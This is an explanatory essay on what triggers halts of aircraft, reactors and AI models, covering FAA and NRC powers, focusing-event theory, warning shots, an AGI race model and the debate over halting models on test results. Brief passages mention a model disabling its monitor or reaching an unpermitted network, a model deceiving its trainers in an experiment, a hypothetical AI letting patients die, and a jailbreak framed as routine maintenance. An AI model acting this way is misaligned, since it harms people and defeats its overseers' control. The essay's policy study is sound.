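# Observable Failures and Latent Hazards as Grounds for Halting Aircraft, Reactors and AI

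## Halts, licences and two kinds of warning

A halt is an order or decision that stops a technology's operation, sale or development until stated conditions are met. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor. The best-known halts came after disasters. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two had crashed within five months. But engineers often learn of a danger before an accident, from a test, an inspection or a calculation. Most of the evidence about the gravest harms from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from such findings, and it is not obvious that they are enough for a halt.

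A halt's trigger is the fact or finding that starts it. The law partly determines what can serve as a trigger, mostly through licences.

### How an agency stops a licensed technology

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines the term to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". This covers both a reactor's operating licence and the certificate by which the FAA approves an aircraft design. An agency that grants a licence can usually suspend it, which stops the activity temporarily, or revoke it permanently.

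The ordinary procedure for suspending or revoking a licence is deliberately slow. Before starting proceedings, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The National Archives' text of a later section makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise". So some orders take effect only after a hearing, while others take effect immediately and the hearing follows.

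The NRC's rules provide for both kinds of warning. Under *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the NRC may act against a licence by alleging either a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions". The operator ordinarily has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, but the order takes effect immediately if the NRC finds that safety requires it. The operator can then ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and NRC staff must persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The officer cannot suspend the order while considering the request.

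In aviation, the FAA usually acts on a design rather than on one operator. Its main instrument is the airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule about a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* requires the FAA to find that an unsafe condition exists in the product and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Neither finding requires an accident. Anyone who flies an aircraft that does not meet a directive commits a new violation with each flight. A directive is a grounding if it forbids further flight until the work is done, but many only require an inspection or repair by a set date.

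The FAA also issues directives at different speeds, as described in its *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Normally the agency proposes a rule, takes comments and then adopts it. If the danger leaves too little time for that, it adopts the rule first and takes comments later. In the most urgent cases, it issues an emergency directive. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, the agency sends this directly to known owners and operators by fax, letter or other means, and it binds each of them on receipt.

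After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order, under a statute that lets its head act at once when safety in the air requires it. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights but not take off again, and gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. The order had no end date and held until the FAA withdrew it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* made the return to service depend on a new directive, which required corrective action before further flight. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots.

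Other products can be suspended or recalled. A suspension stops further sale or use, while a recall also covers units that customers already own. Some statutes let an agency suspend a product before a full hearing if it poses an imminent hazard, meaning that serious harm is likely in the meantime. An operator can also decide to halt without a government order.

### Failures, latent hazards and near misses

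An observable failure is a crash, a leak, a breach or damage that outsiders can see without relying on the operator's analysis. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo jet crashed after its left engine and the pylon joining it to the wing came off during take-off. UPS and FedEx each parked their MD-11s, and the FAA then grounded the whole type (Duster, 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*). When the FAA published its reasons, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), investigators still did not know why the engine had come off, though anyone could see that something was badly wrong.

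A latent hazard is a danger known from tests, inspection, calculation or internal findings before it has caused the feared harm. In September 2019 the FAA received reports of cracks in several Boeing 737NGs, an older relative of the MAX. Workers had found them while converting passenger jets into freighters. The cracks were in fittings that help hold the wing to the body, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019) warned that such cracks could cause loss of control of the aircraft. It cited no accident. The directive covered 1,911 American aircraft and took effect without prior public comment. Operators had seven days to inspect aircraft with more than 30,000 flights, and had to repair any aircraft with a crack before it flew again. By 10 October airlines around the world had inspected 810 of the jets and grounded 38, nearly one in twenty, according to AIN's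 *Operators Ground 38 Boeing 737NGs for Pickle Fork Cracks* (2019).

So a latent hazard can stop aircraft, but the FAA treated the two fleets differently. Every MD-11 had to stay on the ground until it was inspected, whereas a 737NG could keep flying until its inspection was due and was grounded only if the inspection found a crack. A crash may count for more than a crack, but the FAA also knew more in 2019. It knew exactly which part to inspect and estimated that the inspection would take one hour's work, or $85 per aircraft, so it could limit the halt to aircraft with cracks.

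A near miss, which safety engineers also call a precursor, is an event that could have become a serious accident but did not. Michigan Public (2025) reported that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters had 15,214 "close-proximity events" around Reagan National Airport in Washington between October 2021 and December 2024, about one for every 62 commercial flights in or out. In 85 of them the horizontal gap was under 1,500 feet. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not analysed the available data properly or acted on it in time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA had failed to act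 on recommendations from local air traffic controllers. Newsday reported that the FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport only after the collision.

These categories overlap. An engineer can see a cracked fitting but passengers can't, and it counts as latent because the public has to take the engineer's word. Near misses are harder to place. A pilot who sees a helicopter pass underneath has observed something, but 15,214 such events become a pattern only when someone counts them. The NTSB gathered the figures within weeks of the crash, and in Newsday Mary Schiavo, a former Inspector General of the Transportation Department, called the FAA's failure to act on them a "shocking dereliction of duty". The MD-11 grounding order came to cover both categories. Six days after issuing it, the FAA extended it to the DC-10 and MD-10, older models that had played no part in the accident,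 because their engine mountings were similar in design. The hazard in those aircraft was inferred, but the inference came from wreckage, which must have made it far easier to accept.

### The forms that latent evidence takes in AI

Latent evidence about an AI model comes in three main forms. One is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might, for instance, count how many of a series of computer systems a model can break into. Developers and governments can tie such results to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance at which somebody has to act. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) told officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier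 model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or AI systems deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The best-known result is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model may refuse to write an attack on a power company's network but comply when the user presents the job as routine maintenance. A jailbreak is mainly evidence about the safeguards. Its seriousness depends on what the model can do without them, so judging a red-team finding usually also requires an evaluation of the model's capabilities.

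The third form is misbehaviour that a company sees in its own systems during training, testing or internal use. For example, a model working on a programming task might switch off the tool that monitors it or try to reach a network it has no permission to use. This resembles a near miss because something has actually happened. But the company holds the logs, so outsiders may learn of the event late, in part or not at all.

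All three are harder for the public to inspect than a crack in a fitting. An airline can circulate a photograph of a crack, and engineers at another airline can check their aircraft for the same fault. An evaluation score means little to someone who does not know the tasks, the conditions or how hard the testers tried. Under the June order, the measurements are also classified. The government may share them with developers and researchers, but a voter or a city council member would have to take the result on trust.

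### No licence to suspend

The larger difference from aviation and nuclear power is legal. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, the most capable ones, so there is no licence to suspend. A reactor may run only with the NRC's permission, whereas an AI developer may release a model unless a law forbids it, and an official who wants to stop it must first find such a law.

The June order does not create a mandatory licence for new AI models, but it does not prohibit one under another law. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Congress could still pass a licensing statute without any change to the order. Commentators often describe the order more broadly, as having ruled out licensing altogether. Some officials had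 earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* read the final text as forbidding that approach. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote that the order "explicitly bars" mandatory licensing.

The order creates a voluntary system. Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had a 90-day window, which the president dropped, according to the R Street Institute, after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies against Chinese ones. Google and Microsoft had agreed to give the government access before the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order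 creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold.

Without a licence, officials have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a reported jailbreak. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) judges that the department most likely relied on export-control law. An export licence is permission to pass technology to foreigners, not to operate a model, and it sets no safety standard that the model must meet.

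That missing standard matters as much for ending a halt as for starting one. Under both of the FAA's directives on Boeing aircraft, a repair has to meet the aircraft's "certification basis", the requirements the agency used when it first approved the design, so everyone knows at least roughly what counts as a repaired aircraft. No agency has approved a frontier model against any such requirements, so the two sides would have to agree on what counts as fixed while the model is off the market.

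Members of Congress have proposed to fill the gap. A House bill of July 2026 would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). By September, Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The House bill's sponsors unveiled it after an AI system had broken into another company's computers, so even the proposal for a power to halt followed an observable failure.

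A statute would still leave open what should trigger such a power, and whether anyone would dare to use it on the basis of a test. Can a latent hazard, which the public cannot see and has to take on trust, win enough political and legal support for a halt? If it usually cannot, what else could win that support, as an accident does?

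## The view that halts follow accidents

Many people who study regulation would say that there is rarely enough support for a halt when a hazard is latent. A halt immediately costs the airline or the reactor's owner money and leaves customers without service, and these people know what they have lost. The benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, so nobody can point to it. Officials can expect years of criticism for stopping a safe machine, but they usually escape blame for letting a dangerous one run, because most dangerous machines do not fail in any given year. A crash immediately reverses these incentives, and officials then have to justify any failure to act.

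In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this tragedy narrative, a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials pass a law. The main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries get the regulation that suits them. The "tragedies" need not be accidents. Alongside the gas leak at Bhopal, Carpenter and Sin list Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped a food and drug law pass in 1906, and Ralph Nader's report on car safety. But Sinclair and Nader both described harm that was already happening.

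### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the most widely used account of how an event turns into a law. According to the summary in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), Kingdon divided policy-making into three streams that run mostly independently: problems that people want solved, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. Now and then a "policy window" opens, and someone with a proposal can join it to a problem while the politics are favourable. A change in an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, can open a window, and so can a sudden focusing event. Kingdon thought indicators were often not enough by themselves and that problems "need a little push".

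In Kingdon's account, a latent hazard is closest to an indicator. A crack in a fitting or a bad evaluation result appears in an expert's report, and it can open a policy window but will usually need help. That help can come from a policy-maker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on, as well as from an accident. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine because people already suspected that expensive machines were to blame.

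Birkland's own theory applies less readily to a hazard without victims. He defines a potential focusing event as rare, harmful, affecting a particular community, and becoming known to elites and the public at the same time. A latent hazard does not meet this definition, because it has not yet harmed anyone and insiders learn of it first. They therefore have time to settle among themselves how serious it is, which they do not have after an oil spill.

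Even a harmful event may change nothing. In *After Disaster*, Birkland found that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. By 2019 Birkland considered his original theory too mechanical, because an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but does not guarantee change. If the effects of a partial meltdown were too intangible to move Congress very far, an AI evaluation score seems unlikely to prompt a halt.

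### The drug deaths of 1937

The standard example of the tragedy narrative is the American drug law of 1938, which fits Kingdon's scheme closely. By the 1930s most people concerned thought the 1906 law obsolete. In *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Ballentine (1981) writes that the two sides had settled most of their arguments about a replacement by 1937, but that Congress had stalled. Then the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. Many of the patients who died were children with sore throats,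 and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the total number of deaths at 105.

The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and, with help from local officials, recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize the drug because the company had sold it as an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, and the drug contained no alcohol. Ballentine points out that if the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it. So the halt came after the deaths and relied on a labeling rule, much as the Commerce Department probably had to rely on export controls in June 2026.

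Officials had to work to turn the deaths into a statute. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA and was already pressing for a stronger law, complained publicly about having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the Secretary of Agriculture circulated photographs of a six-year-old girl who had died, and FDA officials argued that no new drug should go on sale without a government licence. Congress passed the law the next year. Campbell had also reminded the public of deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another new drug, and of fatal liver damage from cinchophen, a common painkiller. Congress had not acted on these cases, which were spread over years and across different places.

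The elixir disaster of 1937 shows that evidence of a hazard can go unused until people die. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was lethal, but nobody was required to check the journals or run the tests. The law that followed in 1938 gave the government a way to act on such evidence. Ballentine credits its section on new drugs with saving the United States, 25 years later, from a disaster like the one that thalidomide caused in Germany and England. An accident may therefore be needed to create a power of refusal, but not each time an agency uses it. Frontier AI is not yet subject to such a power.

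### Waiting for a warning shot

AI researchers and campaigners call the same idea the warning shot, meaning an AI incident short of catastrophe that people expect to change minds about the larger risk. Early writers on the subject, notably Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, mostly doubted that there would be one, because they thought an AI capable enough to be dangerous would behave well until it could no longer be stopped. People who support preparing for a warning shot now think this is less likely. They argue that developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model with bad aims might act early and clumsily rather than lose its chance. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

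The political argument is that governments are more used to responding to events than acting on foresight. Pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight look infeasible while the case for them rests on something that might happen. An incident makes them easier to adopt, but only for a short time, and officials will use whatever proposals are ready. Supporters therefore want to draft the measures now and, where they can, get people to say in advance what would change their minds, before panic or self-interest sets in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers, and whether researchers could stage convincing ones under controlled conditions. Such a demonstration would present a latent hazard in a form as close as possible to an accident.

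The pessimists agree that governments wait for accidents, but they doubt that an accident will lead to a halt. A model able to take over a data centre would certainly alarm people, but by then it might be impossible to stop. A severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate anything while AI development continued.

The public might also never connect the harm with AI. Suppose an AI that runs intensive-care equipment decides to let patients die. News outlets would report the deaths one hospital at a time, first as the result of a power failure, then of a faulty software update, and most people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. A pathogen designed with AI help need not show any sign of it, and the designer could spread the work over several accounts and models. Cyberattacks are easier to trace, but people mainly notice those that disrupt their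 own lives. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

People can also explain an incident away or draw the opposite lesson from it. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. Experts are no more reliable here than the public. Many safety researchers had expected that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a moment to shut everything down, but when an Anthropic experiment produced roughly this behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant.

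There is a little evidence that an accident would move AI sceptics less than a test result would, the reverse of what one would expect on the accident view. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They would have raised it to only 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1% if an evaluation group found an AI able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics may have expected a strong public reaction to the deaths, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. If so, the accident view would still hold for the public, though not for experts.

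### A race that disaster does not slow

Even an accident that everyone understood might not slow a race between rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it turns out safe, D what a disaster would cost each player, I the cost of the investment, and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

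Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines because a global catastrophe harms both players, whoever caused it. A player deploys as soon as leading has a higher payoff than following. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal, D cancels, and the value at which the race ends is V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner takes everything (S = 0), π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Each player will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but after counting the risk of disaster, deploying has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the players deploy just as early with a worse expected outcome.

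Tan treats a warning shot as news that D is larger than the players thought. This news alone changes nothing, because D cancels out. But if each player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels out, and a warning shot can speed up the race, because the more a player fears disaster, the more it wants to finish first.

The algebra behind the cancellation is correct, but the result depends on how the model defines holding back. In Tan's follower payoff, the rival deploys anyway at the same risk, so waiting does not make a player any safer. The comparison leaves out the case in which both wait and the risk falls as safety research continues. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun. In a 2025 model for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead let the players choose beforehand whether to race. Mutual restraint is stable in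 that model if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each side believes that the other will deploy regardless. A warning shot that visibly frightened both governments might change that belief.

An AI accident would probably also change people's estimates of more than D. They seem at least as likely to conclude that AI is harder to control than they thought, which means a lower π, and π does not cancel. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the value at which players deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25, so a warning shot can delay deployment even on Tan's own formula. But this would not help much if AGI were worth thousands of times what it cost to build, since V would then be far above either figure. A player whose own system caused the accident might also decide that its rival's system was safer, and a larger D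 would then be a reason to hold back.

Tan acknowledges that real players may have unequal amounts to lose, and says a warning shot could still help by prompting governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make the winner share the prize, or make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The forfeit depends on certification rather than harm because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential disaster. A halt would also change the payoffs, but a national halt binds only one of the two players.

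### What earlier warnings led to

If rivalry between states is the problem, past treaties are reasonable evidence to consider. The table lists seven events that drew the world's attention to a larger danger and shows whether a new binding agreement followed each one.

| Event | New binding agreement |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | None |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
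| Chernobyl reactor disaster, 1986 | Two conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | None, but states revised existing health rules |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | None, only a voluntary action plan |
| Ebola outbreak in West Africa, 2014 | None |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 |

These seven cases are famous ones rather than a sample, so comparing them is more useful than extrapolating from the rate of three in seven. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, so severity alone does not explain why their outcomes differed. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, its source was beyond dispute, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft a treaty that both Cold War blocs would sign. With COVID-19, governments disagreed about where the virus came from. The resulting agreement took more than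 three years, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. AI has no equivalent of the atomic agency, and its accidents may well be hard to attribute.

An agreement does not necessarily halt a technology, either. The Chernobyl conventions require states to notify one another of an accident and provide for assistance afterwards, but neither shuts down a reactor. Only the Montreal Protocol took products off the market, and it fits the accident view worst. The ozone hole was damage, but scientists found it with instruments, and nobody could name a person it had killed. Chemists had predicted ozone loss in 1974, but industry fought regulation for a decade, so the prediction was not enough by itself. Measuring the loss was enough once the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell.

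### The halts that nobody studies

The ozone case suggests an objection to this argument. Scholars of focusing events start from disasters and ask what followed, so their work can show that some disasters lead to laws but not how often governments act without one. Birkland admits a related weakness. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive" because one can tell how much attention an event commanded only by looking back at its effects. If every event that mattered were labelled a focusing event afterwards, it would be easy to conclude that only focusing events matter.

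Regulators have halted whole groups of reactors and aircraft before any serious accident, so the claim that governments stop a technology *only* after visible harm is false as it stands. A halt that prevents an accident is easy to forget because it leaves no wreckage and leads to no commission of inquiry. Few histories of regulation will discuss the grounding of Boeing 737NGs with cracked fittings, for example. Even when such a halt works, people who complained about the cost can go on saying that it was unnecessary.

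The accident view still has a good deal of evidence behind it where a legislature must create the power to halt a technology from nothing, as Congress had to in 1937. Kingdon and Birkland were explaining how problems reach the top of a crowded political agenda. An agency that already licenses a technology can act without that level of attention if it makes a finding that its own rules allow it to act on. Quiet halts are therefore to be expected where such rules exist, though many of the rules were written after deaths. Even where the power is missing, an accident is not always sufficient to produce a halt. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and no federal halt came in the months that followed.

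## Whether a test result should be enough: the case for and the case against

Legislatures usually create a power to halt a technology only after an accident, but that doesn't mean they should wait for one. Congress now has several AI bills to consider, and much of the argument is about what a regulator should have to show before it can take a model off the market. Some people think a bad test result should be enough, while others think a power to act on test results would do more damage than the models would.

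### Harms that cannot be undone

The case for acting on a test is mostly the case for licensing. A manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that a design is safe before airlines may carry passengers in it, and hardly anyone would prefer to wait for a crash to reveal a flaw. On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that took the FAA as its model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Without waiting for anyone to be hurt, the government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that presented unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government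 should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

After an aircraft crashes, investigators can study the wreckage while the rest of the fleet stays on the ground. An AI disaster might not leave that opportunity. No one can recall a pathogen that is already spreading, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after thieves have copied them. If the first accident were of this kind, a rule that requires an accident before a halt would permit the halt only when it was too late to help.

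*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares its proposed measures to a fire-resistant building code, which prevents fires, rather than to a fire escape. Developers would name dangerous abilities, test for them at set intervals, and commit beforehand to what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Parts of this already exist. Since 2023 China has required providers of AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before release, though the assessment is largely about content, including whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines", which call for more oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to define at least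 one level of ability that no current model has reached, so that the authorities can prepare for it. Acting on a threshold therefore has official support in several places, but it is unclear whether a regulator would enforce a red line against a popular product.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. (This is the same Carpenter who wrote with Sin about regulation after tragedies.) They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is the sum of the losses from each disaster so far:

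X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. Suppose disasters occur at random, on average once every 50 years (an invented figure). The chance of seeing none in the first five years is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, so five years without a disaster are likely even if the danger is real. An analyst who looks only at that record will still put the expected loss at zero.

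Drug regulators can rely on the record more easily, because a new drug mostly harms people in familiar ways, such as liver damage, and what they don't know is how often. Nobody has a complete list of what an AI model could do. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group of people write detailed disaster scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In a 2024 questionnaire, the federal government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind speed.

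This supports taking unseen hazards seriously, but it does not go as far as supporting a halt. Carpenter and colleagues take no position on how governments should use the estimates, and two of them have elsewhere doubted that compulsory tests backed by government barriers would be feasible. The group also expects its method to calm people at times, since an underwriter who has to estimate the probability of a vivid scenario may find that it is very unlikely.

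Supporters of early action also object to who benefits from a demand for proof. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. With AI the problem is circular, because developers hold most of the evidence and have little incentive to look for more. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting, all of which an opponent of halts could accept.

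Some people who favour testing think that just before release is the wrong time for it. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that there will be pressure to finish pre-release checks quickly and that they could easily be rushed. A model can also leak or be misused inside the company, even if it never goes on sale. Toner would rather assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Regular assessment fits the argument from irreversible harm better than a check at launch, but it would extend the government's reach to products not yet offered to the public.

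### A jailbreak for every model

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department's letter about a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Critics of that order have made the fullest case against halting a model over a test result. They first argue that such results are common. AI Village has run two public events at the DEF CON security conference, one with the Department of Defense participating, where people tried to break the safeguards of AI models. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) describes weak guardrails as a fundamental limitation of language models, comparable to hallucination. It argues that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so the government could not apply one consistently and would have to either ban every frontier model or choose which companies to punish.

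The R Street Institute compares AI to ordinary software, in which engineers constantly find and patch flaws. It worries that the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. In June, according to Anthropic, the testers had got the model to find a few minor software flaws that were already public. If that is enough to stop a product, a competitor or a hostile researcher can probably find grounds for stopping any product.

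A false alarm is also more harmful than it may appear. Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner after they are reported, and according to AI Village, many independent programmers now rely on AI models to keep up. Halting a model that finds flaws takes it away from these programmers, many of whom work unpaid on software that everyone uses, while attackers can switch to other tools. A halt meant to improve security can therefore reduce it, and a break-in during the halt may be irreversible, as may the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

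The remaining objection is that officials could use the power to halt AI models for political ends. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court when the June letter arrived. The R Street Institute concludes that a power this flexible will be used again, by this administration or another, against any company that becomes inconvenient. Even if the June order was not retaliation, an official can threaten a halt for some other reason when the evidence is a test that few people can check, and a company may give way before any order comes. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*,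 expect companies to hold back new models if they can't predict when this will happen. A compulsory approval process might be more predictable, but Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes the objection that it would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in the regulators.

Supporters of testing can reply that much of this criticism applies to a bad procedure rather than to testing itself. Amodei proposed an independent assessment in defined areas of risk, not a tip-off followed by a letter on a Friday evening. Supporters can also argue that if no safeguard holds for long against a determined attacker, safeguards cannot make a model with truly dangerous abilities safe, and the only choices are to withhold the model or accept the risk. The claim that every model has a jailbreak is therefore reassuring only about models that could not do much harm.

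### Counting only the added risk

The R Street Institute also reports that the jailbreak technique behind the June order worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. This is partly a complaint about fairness, but it also raises the question of what a halt achieves if customers can get the same help from a rival. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that one should judge a model anyone can download by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They found the research at the time too thin to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

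Carpenter and colleagues describe one attempt by RAND researchers to measure the risk a language model adds. Teams of experts played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and the model made little difference to the plans. The study dates from early 2024, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. But it shows that people can test for added risk and that the result can be reassuring.

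It is hard to choose what to compare a model with. A search engine is a fairly stable baseline, but rival models are not. Suppose that each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best one already on sale, and that regulators ignore any increase of that size. After ten releases the danger has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, though no single release gave grounds for a halt. Comparison with rivals also gives companies a reason not to go first. The first company to sell a dangerous ability might face a halt, but the second could argue that it was adding little harm because the ability was already on sale.

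If two products are equally dangerous, a government could stop both. Anthropic (2026) took roughly this approach in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside Amodei's essay, under which an agency would hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards. The agency would find it hard to single out one company, but also much harder to order any halt, because it would have to confront several large companies and their customers at once. The approach also would not help with models that people have already downloaded, or with those from countries where American regulators have no power. The argument from added risk is hard to answer for these models, because halting an American model would have all the drawbacks of a halt and remove very little of the danger.

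### How sure a regulator should be

Few people on either side would object to halting a model that was certain to cause a massacre, or would insist on halting one because of a trivial flaw. Most of the disagreement is about how sure the regulator should be. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of a halt. If the halt would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering when

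pL > C, or p > C/L

If a halt costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion (again, invented numbers), the halt is worthwhile when the chance of the harm is above 5%. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a court applying that standard would refuse a worthwhile halt whenever the chance of the harm was between 5% and 50%.

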